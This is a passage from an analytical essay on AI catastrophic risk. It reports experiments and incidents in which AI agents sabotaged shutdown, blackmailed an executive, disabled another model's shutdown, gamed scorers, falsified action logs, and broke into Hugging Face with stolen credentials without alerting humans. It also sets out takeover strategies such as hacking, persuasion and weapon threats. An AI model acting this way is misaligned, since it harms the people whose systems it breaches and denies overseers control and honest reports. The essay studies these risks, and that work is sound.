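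These examples show that politicians paid attention to catastrophe, but not that they neglected anything else as a result. California's legislature, for example, dealt with both kinds of risk in 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but within about a month he signed 17 other AI bills, on matters such as deepfakes and disclosure of training data. The fight over catastrophic risk evidently didn't stop the legislature from passing those bills, though it might have passed more without that fight. *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* draws on surveys of officials from 2022 and 2023, but their opinions don't show what they would otherwise have worked on.

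Britain provides better evidence for the critics. In February 2025, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute therefore dropped a present harm from its priorities in favour of what ministers called more serious risks. But those risks included fraud and child sexual abuse, which are also present harms, as well as weapons and cyberattacks. The change fits Gebru's more recent complaint better. According to Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, she told CNN that geopolitical rivalry, as well as concern about hypothetical machines, draws attention away from discrimination and corporate power.

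Whether funding for research on extinction risk reduces funding for research on present harms probably depends on where the money comes from. A donor who gives to AI safety because she fears extinction might otherwise have given to pandemic research, in which case her gift takes nothing from work on bias. A university department with one post to fill has to choose more directly between the two fields. Measuring the effect would require tracking such budgets over time and estimating where the money would otherwise have gone, which is much harder than running a survey.

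In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long. They found that people become more concerned about AI when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. People who fear a takeover may therefore need public concern about present harms more than they compete with it for attention.

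### How smaller harms could add up to a catastrophe

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions whether present harms and existential risks are as separate as both camps assume. She calls a risk decisive if one abrupt event could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The standard example is Bostrom's imaginary superintelligence that takes over the world's resources to make paperclips, as it was told to do. She calls a risk accumulative if many smaller harms gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

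Her main scenario is set in 2040, and one strand begins with privacy. Homes are full of connected devices, even fridges and mirrors, which criminals hack to steal people's identities. Propagandists use personal data to tailor lies to each reader, and forged messages imitate people's friends so well that nobody knows what to believe. Governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance. People start censoring themselves and stop trusting their institutions. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, already unstable because of AI trading, and people are too divided and suspicious to cooperate to restore order. Riots spread, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

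This story ends with no AI system in charge, so it describes an existential catastrophe but not a takeover. It also differs from gradual disempowerment, in which the economy might keep growing after people lose control of it.

The weakest step is the last one, from a terrible crisis to a permanent collapse. Earlier civilisations fell without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But connections also help people recover. During the pandemic, laboratories in several countries produced vaccines within a year. She sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative route is less plausible than the decisive one. How likely either is remains unknown, and she wants researchers to build simulations to find out.

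Her argument gives people who worry about extinction a reason to care about privacy, but Gebru and Bender don't need that reason. A woman whose medical records end up online has been wronged even if civilisation is in no danger.

### Which remedies both camps could support

The camps have agreed on more than their arguments suggest. The DAIR statement was a reply to the open letter that Marcus signed, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks. According to Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), the letter asked laboratories to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4 and use the time to develop shared safety rules. Gebru and her colleagues rejected the letter's view of the future but supported some of its proposals, including watermarks to identify AI-made media. They also wanted companies to disclose their training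 data and model designs.

Some failures also have the same cause, a bad proxy for what the designers wanted. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that software used by American hospitals underestimated how ill Black patients were. Its designers had used the cost of a patient's past care as a proxy for medical need, but the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. The simulated agent with the bucket over its head was also following a bad proxy. Outside testers who look for such errors could protect patients now and might catch more dangerous errors later.

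Incident reports could also help both camps. If OpenAI had been required to report the Medicare break-in promptly, a privacy regulator could have checked sooner whether patients were affected, and safety researchers could have studied how the agent got around the site's refusals. Kasirzadeh proposes that separate bodies monitor sectors such as finance and share their findings, while a central authority oversees the most advanced systems, somewhat as inspectors monitor nuclear material.

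Other remedies address only present harms or only the risk of takeover. A pause in training would not have helped Williams, because the software that misidentified him was already in use. Hooker objects that a slowdown led by a few large companies would let them dictate the pace to everyone else. Disclosure can also set the two concerns against each other, since publishing a model's design could make theft somewhat easier for the thieves Christiano worries about. Companies could show the details to inspectors in confidence, but that would leave out the artists, gig workers and migrants whom Gebru and her colleagues want to have a say.

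## What experiments and real incidents show about AI acting against instructions

Arguments about a takeover depend on claims about how AI systems behave, some of which researchers can test. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) evaluated the quality of 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape its developers' control, such as deceiving people or making copies of itself. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible" on this evidence.

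This label describes how strong the evidence is, not how likely the risk is. A witness's account of a burglar seen from far away on a dark night is weak evidence, but that doesn't make the burglary unlikely. Likewise, weak studies can't show that the risk is small.

### How the review rated the evidence

Three of the authors separately judged each study on three kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether a study measures what it claims to measure. For example, a model that correctly answers questions about itself may understand its situation, or it may have memorised the answers. Content validity is whether the study covers the whole property, and external validity is whether the results would hold in real use. The raters marked each kind as reasonable, doubtful or insufficient, and the majority rating was final.

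Uuk and colleagues classed a study's evidence as speculative if it had even one insufficient mark. Among the other studies, those with at least two reasonable marks counted as highly plausible if they found the property and highly implausible if they didn't. The rest counted as weakly plausible or weakly implausible. The researchers then combined the studies of each property and worked out how stricter or more lenient raters might have changed the result.

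| Property | Assessments | Rating | With stricter raters | With more lenient raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and acting without supervision) | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (making and maintaining copies of itself) | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning a wrong goal that fits the training) | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
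| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting flaws in the score) | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation (resisting shutdown) | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowing what it is and whether it is in a test) | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
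| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

There are 25 assessments because some studies covered several properties. Only one received a "highly" rating, and it found that models lacked situational awareness. No study received a reasonable mark for external validity.

The evidence is broadest for deception. Six of the seven assessments found some, but most of the studies prompted the models to deceive or strongly guided them towards it. The evidence for reward hacking is narrower but in one way more worrying. In one study, researchers trained models on tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat on. In fewer than 1% of trials, the models went on to rewrite the code that calculated their reward, though nobody had trained them to do that. Further training against cheating did not eliminate this behaviour.

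All three raters list an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training. The institute campaigns on this risk, so one might expect the raters to find strong evidence for it, which makes their modest verdict more credible than a dramatic one would have been. The raters also favoured influential studies, which tend to have striking results. On the other hand, the review covers only models from mid-2025 or earlier and leaves out passive loss of control.

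### Why models sometimes resist shutdown

The best-known experiment on resistance to shutdown comes from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that looks for dangerous behaviour in AI systems. Palisade gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even after being told to allow the shutdown.

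Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment designed to find out why this happens. The researchers ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each version of the test. They counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately requested the next problem, so trying to save its answers first counted as noncompliance.

Gemini complied with shutdown 7% of the time when it had no advance warning. When the researchers warned it that a shutdown message might come and told it to comply, compliance rose to 84%. It rose to 100% when they also made clear that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems, and stayed there when they added that they would wipe the model and replace it with a newer one. With the clearer instructions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini never tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs each.

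The researchers concluded that the models had received conflicting instructions. Similarly, an employee whose manager tells her to finish a report by five and to leave the building at four may stay late even if she has no desire to be there. To check this, the researchers asked the models to shut down only after they had finished the problems, and all three complied every time.

The models may also have treated the situation as a game. In a third of the runs where Gemini received no warning and failed to comply, its written reasoning included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle. There were fewer failures after a warning, but 89% of them included the same speculation.

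Google has an interest in a harmless explanation for its own model's behaviour. Clearer wording also doesn't always work this well. Palisade still found some resistance with its own clearer instructions, and the DeepMind team got worse results with Palisade's wording than with its own. Google DeepMind therefore treats the behaviour as a sign that small changes in wording can cause accidents, and as poor evidence about whether models value their own survival.

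A commenter on the DeepMind post objected that the results fit instrumental convergence because the model, like Omohundro's chess robot, reasoned that it couldn't finish its task if someone shut it down. A clear instruction outweighed that reasoning, but developers can't write an instruction against every harmful shortcut a model might find. One of the researchers replied that avoiding shutdown to finish one assigned task is different from learning in training to preserve oneself whatever the task.

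The researchers have a good case against a survival instinct, but Omohundro's argument doesn't depend on one. The experiment does show that clear instructions could outweigh what led 2025 models to avoid shutdown, at least in a simple test.

### Blackmail, and models that protect other models

Conflicting instructions explain some other results less well. In a study Anthropic published in 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave 16 leading models access to a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the messages revealed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs.

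Uuk and colleagues point out that the scenario left harmful action as the only way for a model to protect its goal, so the model may simply have been solving the puzzle it was given. But role-play doesn't fully explain the behavior. In a version that asked Claude to consider whether the situation was real, Claude used blackmail in about 55% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real, and in about 7% of those where it concluded it was being tested. If Claude had only been playing along with a story, we would expect the opposite.

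Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz tested whether models would protect one another. Fortune (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash disabled another model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when the two had a history of positive interactions. A Google DeepMind team had found that scheming and sabotage for self-preservation almost disappeared when prompts didn't stress the importance of the model's goal. But Dawn Song, one of the Berkeley researchers, said her team's prompts contained no language stressing the goal's importance.

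Instrumental convergence doesn't clearly predict this result, because saving another model doesn't obviously help a model with its own task. The models may be imitating the loyalty between friends in the human writing they learned from. Whatever the cause, this behavior would be a problem for any developer who relied on one model to report or switch off another.

Researchers can also read too much into such behaviour. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared work on scheming AI with the ape language studies of the 1970s, in which scientists were too quick to see human abilities in apes. More realistic tests would help, but Uuk and colleagues note that such tests may be impossible to run responsibly for the most dangerous properties. The most convincing test of whether a model would attack the outside world is to give it the chance, which several organisations did by accident in July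 2026.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must break into a program through one particular flaw and bring back a piece of data as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the flaw can't be used to break in. OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on the test, each supposedly isolated from the others.

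The most detailed outside account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes how an agent with an impossible task found a way to leave messages for other agents on a shared internal system. Over the next few days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, and one agent sent hundreds of assignments to others.

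*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents found a general way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks within four hours. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would check how they got each answer, so they spent days trying to fool that check. OpenAI's version had no such check, and they could have received full marks by submitting the answers.

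That effort led about 700 of them to Hugging Face to look for information about the scorer. They used stolen credentials, ran their own code on its servers and accessed private data. Early accounts, such as one in Fortune (2026), described the agents as looking for answers to the test. METR later examined 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It classified about 60% as mainly seeking information about the scorer and about 30% as mainly seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

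Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to his data because it considered this manipulation. But such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found that only a handful of agents considered alerting a human and none tried to.

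The agents also worked on falsifying the records of their actions. They tested this successfully in at least 96 transcripts, but the falsifications were all small and easy to spot. In the cases METR saw, the falsification was meant to deceive the automated scorer. METR found only rare and mostly weak attempts to deceive people, such as giving malicious code a harmless description.

These findings have limits. METR's two investigators and Greenblatt, who works for the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, spent only six days at OpenAI. The company set the scope of the inquiry and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators had so much text to read that they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. A model's written reasoning may also differ from what drives its behaviour.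 The figures for motives are therefore rough, but the messages and the break-in are well documented.

### Anthropic's disclosure and the British tests

Anthropic found similar problems in its own tests. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. A malicious software package from its Mythos 5 model ran on 15 systems. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder.

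Two days before Anthropic's disclosure, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking test, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026), describes the attempts as unsuccessful and, as far as AISI knows, harmless.

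AISI had made the test permissive on purpose. It gives agents access to the open internet and disables some safety filters to find out what models can do, according to its *Incident Report*. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI named five possible contributing factors, and that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. AISI still had not expected behaviour this severe. It reported "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours", according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

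AISI is unlikely to have staged an incident to show off the developers' new models, though some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt. It sells no models and had to admit that it had lost track of its own test.

### Early power-seeking, or test-gaming by badly contained software

People who fear a takeover can see these incidents as an early form of power-seeking. Agents with a narrow goal gathered passwords, access and collaborators, much as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. If this reading is right, we would expect agents to collect access they don't need for the task, try to keep it afterwards, and behave similarly in ordinary work. We would also expect this behavior to increase as agents become more capable, unless developers can train it out of them.

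The agents may also have been badly contained software gaming its tests. Training had rewarded them for high scores, many of the tasks were impossible, and weak barriers left other ways to score. If so, agents will misbehave mostly when they can't succeed honestly, and they will abandon a target that doesn't help their score. Solvable tasks, clear rules and better barriers should then prevent most of the misbehavior.

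Much of the evidence points to poor containment. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In early July, agents' activity caused an outage on the internal system they later used for messages. OpenAI investigated, paused some evaluations, and restarted them on 7 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models were running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the safeguards on OpenAI's public products would have identified the attack as unsafe.

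The agents' behaviour also mostly fits test-gaming. They became less interested in Hugging Face partly because they found nothing there that helped them fool the scorer. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their runs, because the results might help others cheat. In one message, a volunteer was asked to accept "permadeath". An agent that valued its own survival above all else would not have agreed to this, but agreeing makes sense if the aim was for as many agents as possible to pass.

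But the agents did more than their tasks required. METR found that 66 of the 100 agents it examined had a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, and 44 were partly exploring whatever they could reach. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was researching public spending, so the behaviour is not confined to hacking tests.

Unclear instructions may have contributed at AISI, but they don't explain the July attack well. ExploitGym's instructions allowed agents to use only the specified flaw, and the agents discussed that rule at length while looking for ways around it. However, OpenAI had trained its agents to cooperate with other agents in some situations, so they may have treated messages from one another as instructions.

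Test-gaming therefore explains more of what happened, but it doesn't rule out power-seeking, since these agents gamed the test by gaining access to other people's computers. In Thorstad's terms, this was goal pursuit because they sought something useful for many purposes, but it wasn't catastrophic goal pursuit. The attack does weaken his bank-robbery comparison, because some of the agents wrote down ethical doubts and then carried on.

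The incidents also make some of the ratings by Uuk and colleagues look out of date. The agents knew that they were in a test, identified others working on the same task, and planned around how they expected OpenAI to score them. Even though they were wrong about the scorer, this is hard to reconcile with a rating of "weakly implausible" for situational awareness. Real incidents have the external validity that the experiments lacked, but they have no control group, so they don't show how the same agents would have behaved with solvable tasks.

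Researchers could find out by running such a comparison in a properly sealed environment. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Before that investigation began, METR had called for companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers study the causes of the most serious ones, The Decoder reports.

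### What was missing for a takeover attempt

The agents had some of what a takeover attempt would need. They coordinated in large numbers, kept going for days and were willing to break into systems they knew were off limits. None of them reported the others, which supports Shulman's worry about using AI systems to police one another. But they had no obvious way to reach a human, and a system assigned to monitor others might behave differently.

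The AI systems had no apparent aim beyond passing the test, for themselves or for one another. METR found no evidence of a goal that lasting control over people would help them achieve.

The agents still depended on OpenAI's computers. Early on 12 July a large share of them stopped at the same moment, probably because an external process ended their runs, and activity then fell sharply. When Hugging Face cut off access the next day, one of the remaining agents decided to wait for the service to recover, and another posted that its credential no longer worked. A system trying to take control would have prepared other ways to get access, or at least hidden what it was doing from the people who could stop it.

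Human oversight did little to keep the damage limited. OpenAI noticed the attack so late that the extent of the damage depended largely on the goals the agents happened to have.

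## Whether people could stop such systems, and how likely experts think a takeover is

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get a better score. If they had been trying to gain control, the outcome would have depended on whether anyone could stop them. BetaKit reports that in October Christiano saw a "real chance" that within 6 to 18 months humanity would find it very hard to prevail against AI systems that wanted to escape human control. He called the harm from this year's incidents very small.

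### What an AI system could use against people

*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) lists advantages that Christiano expects AI systems to have in hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons, which could help a takeover succeed. The evidence is strongest for hacking, since agents have already broken into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal. Hacking can also help AI systems gain the other advantages, because an agent doesn't need a body to steal money, secrets and computing power.

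Persuasion matters because people might not all be on the same side. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports that Christiano expects such a system to recruit human allies and set groups with conflicting goals against each other. Suppose a government orders every large data centre to close. Some people hear that AI has gone rogue, others that ministers are using AI as an excuse to seize power, and others that a technology company is behind it all. If each story has convincing evidence, the police officers and engineers told to carry out the order may not know whether to obey.

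Robots and weapons depend more on future progress. In his interview with Patel, Shulman suggests that AI systems could deter an attack by threatening to use biological weapons, much as countries do with nuclear weapons. They could also offer technology to countries that cooperate. The offer may be harder to resist than the threat, since a country that refuses has to worry about a neighbour that accepts.

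AI systems could also outnumber people. In a lecture that BetaKit (2026) covered, Christiano said that if progress since 2018 is a guide, the world could have billions of systems in four years that outperform the best humans at everything and think much faster. Even a company with only enough chips to run 100,000 copies of a model, each working ten times as fast as a person and never stopping, would get as much done in a week as 4.2 million people working 40 hours each. But the copies could not make a cell culture grow faster or a ship cross the Pacific sooner, and they might all make the same mistake.

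### What people would still have on their side

People make the chips that AI systems run on, operate the power stations and repair the data centres. An AI system that killed everyone tomorrow would probably lose its electricity soon afterwards. To keep running, it would need robots that could do this work, or people willing to keep doing it.

This is a strong reason to doubt a sudden extermination in the near future, but a weaker reason to doubt a takeover as Christiano defines it, because people could keep working without being in charge. Power station staff in an occupied country, for example, often keep doing their jobs. A technician who replaces a faulty server may not know whose program is running on it.

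Control of the hardware also helps only if people are willing to switch it off. Hospitals, banks and armies that relied on AI would suffer if it stopped, and each country would worry that its rivals had kept their AI running. Theft makes AI harder to stop, because a company can shut down only its own computers. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports Christiano's claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of the companies' work on algorithms. Christiano thinks fixing the security would take months, possibly a year.

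Defenders can use AI too. A software company can have a model find and fix flaws in its code before an attacker finds them. This helps less at a hospital that runs 15-year-old software nobody maintains. Shulman's worry that the defending systems might share the attackers' motives also applies here, but some defences can be simple programs that have no motives, such as one that raises an alarm when a test connects to an outside website. OpenAI's new alarm for unexpected internet use is one example.

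Early detection may matter most, because it determines how many chances an attacker gets. Suppose breaking into a well-guarded system takes ten steps and an agent has an 80% chance of completing each one. It will complete all ten only about 11% of the time, so guards who notice the first failure and lock it out will usually stop it. If they take longer to notice, as OpenAI did in July when it took about a week, the agent can keep trying. After 20 independent attempts, it has about a 90% chance of having succeeded at least once.

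Developers will find it hard to detect a dangerous system before releasing it if it behaves well only when it recognises a test. According to Gibbs, Christiano said in Toronto that systems already adjust their behaviour to what the evaluator seems to be looking for.

The dispute is partly about what happens after the first failure. Christiano thinks that if a far more capable model, which he calls GPT-10, caused an incident like the one in July, humanity might struggle to recover. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees but doubts that many other people believe it. He also describes milder endings, in which the system gets its reward and loses interest in further control, or people notice the problem while they can still fix it. His argument for the worse ending is that a system that had secretly taken over its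 grading would have a reason to protect what it had gained, and might need ever more control to do so. That is possible, but the agents in July mostly abandoned targets that did not help their score.

### What the capability tests measure

METR has the best-known measure of how long a task an AI system can handle. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's time horizon. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the horizon was four minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), three hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 the horizon grew 180-fold, doubling about every five months. Companies have since built stronger models.

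A 12-hour horizon does not mean that a model can be trusted with 12 hours of work. Claude Opus 4.5, the version before Opus 4.6, had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The estimate is also imprecise, with plausible values ranging above 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited data. Nobody in these tests tries to stop the model, whereas people would try to during a takeover.

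Britain's AI Security Institute runs a test that looks more like an attack, using a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over completely. The Institute estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts, the first model to do so. But nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The July attack on Hugging Face partly makes up for this weakness because it targeted a real company's security, but it provides little evidence of how agents would fare against a military network whose staff expected them.

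### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

All of these defences take time, and people would have less of it if AI systems started improving one another quickly. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, in Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, reports that Claude already "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks. That figure does not show how much faster the work goes.

METR tried to measure the speed directly. It studied internal data at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings on 5 November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval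 of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its rough guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. In informal polls, those using its best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considers the polls very weak evidence. A large personal gain can also come with a much smaller one for the company. For example, if a researcher spends half her week writing code and half waiting for experiments, and AI makes only the coding 12 times faster, she gets through her work about 1.8 times as fast.

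People also misjudge their own speed. In a trial METR published in 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. Those tools are now out of date. METR (2026) explained that newer ones are harder to test because developers don't want to give them up, which affects the tasks they submit to a trial.

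Until November, published estimates of the speed-up were below two times. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that Anthropic had estimated at least 1.5 times when it released Opus 5.5 about six weeks earlier, and about 1.7 times for a later model, Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released. From public models alone, one could still argue that there was one jump, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace.

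Patel asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if progress had doubled. Unreleased models might help explain this, because customers can't pay for a model they can't use. The benchmarks might also exaggerate how useful the models have become. METR itself warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the past year look faster by comparison. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment.

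The findings are good evidence that AI is helping people do AI research faster, but much weaker evidence that an intelligence explosion has begun. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes METR's understanding that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. As long as that is true, people limit how fast AI can advance its own development. METR found no bottleneck that would clearly stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view changed several times during the study. A year of faster progress is also too short to show that the pace will last, let alone keep rising.

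Companies' assurances about this risk deserve similar caution. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. That finding didn't show that the model was dangerous. According to thezvi, METR later agreed that the risk was low but questioned the method of an Anthropic risk report.

### What the probabilities refer to

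Christiano's several public estimates can seem inconsistent because they are answers to different questions. In September, he put the risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. A steady 4% a year would add up to only about 11.5% over three years, so he must have thought the risk would rise after the first year.

In November he told Patel that the risk of a takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He may have meant only the rough size of the risk, and his September figure of 4% would also fit that description, since in ratio terms it is closer to 10% than to 1%. News reports gave his estimate as "about 10%", which would be more than double the September figure. He probably became more worried between September and November, since he also raised his estimate of the chance of sustained acceleration,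 but how much more worried is unclear.

Christiano's "coin flip" applies only if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. In that case he would expect roughly even odds of a takeover, but he hopes for much better odds because he thinks developers won't do this (Christiano and Wiblin). The overall probability also depends on how likely that path is. For example, if there were a 20% chance of the fastest path and the risk on every other path averaged 10%, the overall risk would be 18%.

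Christiano also told Patel there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. That is a forecast of what companies might build. For a takeover to happen, the system would also have to seek control.

He also told a Toronto audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. Cancer causes about a quarter of deaths in Canada, so his claim implies a lifetime risk of roughly a quarter or more. That estimate covers a much longer period than his other figures and includes only deaths.

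Christiano says all such numbers are subjective. He has no quantitative model, and there are no similar past events from which to calculate a rate. His figures show how worried he is and whether he has changed his mind, but the difference between 10% and 15% is not a measurement.

Surveys have larger samples, but the answers are just as subjective. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. "Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" (2024) reports that the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Another group of respondents estimated the chance of the same outcome happening because people could not control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. A narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it, so the wording evidently affected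 the answers. People who worry about AI may also have been more willing to respond.

In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and AI experts how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. "Forecasting Existential Risks" (2023) reports median estimates of 0.38% from the superforecasters and 3% from the AI experts. Neither figure covers a takeover that people survive.

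| Who and when | Event | Period | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | One year; three years | None | 4%; 15% |
| Christiano to Patel, November 2026 | Takeover | One year | None | Closer to 10% than 1% |
| Christiano in Christiano and Wiblin, November 2026 | Takeover | Not stated | Developers take the fastest and easiest path | About 50% |
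| Christiano to Patel, November 2026 | Superintelligence, with or without a takeover | One year | Development does not slow | About 33% |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment caused by AI | Not stated | None | Median 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | The same, because people cannot control AI | Not stated | None | Median 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | None | Median 3% |
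| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | None | Median 0.38% |

Some disagreements remain even when people answer the same question. In the tournament, the AI experts' estimate was about eight times the superforecasters'. The institute later had 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics discuss their differences at length, and reported the results in "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk" (2024). At the end, the worried group still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%.

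Superforecasters earned their good records mostly on questions that resolve within a few years, so those records do not settle how likely a takeover is. Both they and the experts also underestimated AI progress. In the tournament, the superforecasters' median forecast for when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and the experts' was 2030, but systems reached that standard in 2025. This weakens any low estimate that depends on slow progress.

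Other sceptics expect rapid progress but see little danger. Jerry Kaplan, who lectures on AI at Stanford, has argued that companies may already have built something like artificial general intelligence. In Mounk's *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, Kaplan compares the chance of AI wiping out humanity to that of aliens landing tomorrow. Because he already accepts that the systems are capable, evidence that agents sought lasting control when they had a real chance to get it would challenge his view more directly than faster benchmark gains would.

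## Why privacy and liability law do not by themselves address a takeover

If the threat of lawsuits over an AI disaster made AI companies careful enough, governments might not need special rules to prevent a takeover. This reasoning works well for ordinary accidents, but it assumes that the company can pay and that someone will still be able to make it pay. Privacy law may not apply at all, because an AI system can escape human control without misusing anyone's personal information.

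### How the threat of paying makes firms careful

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, sets out the standard theory of accident liability in *Liability for Accidents* (2008). A firm can make an accident less likely by spending money on care. If it has to pay for all the harm it causes, it chooses the spending *x* that minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, where *h* is the harm an accident would do and *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident at that level of spending. This sum is the firm's spending on care plus the damages it can expect to pay.

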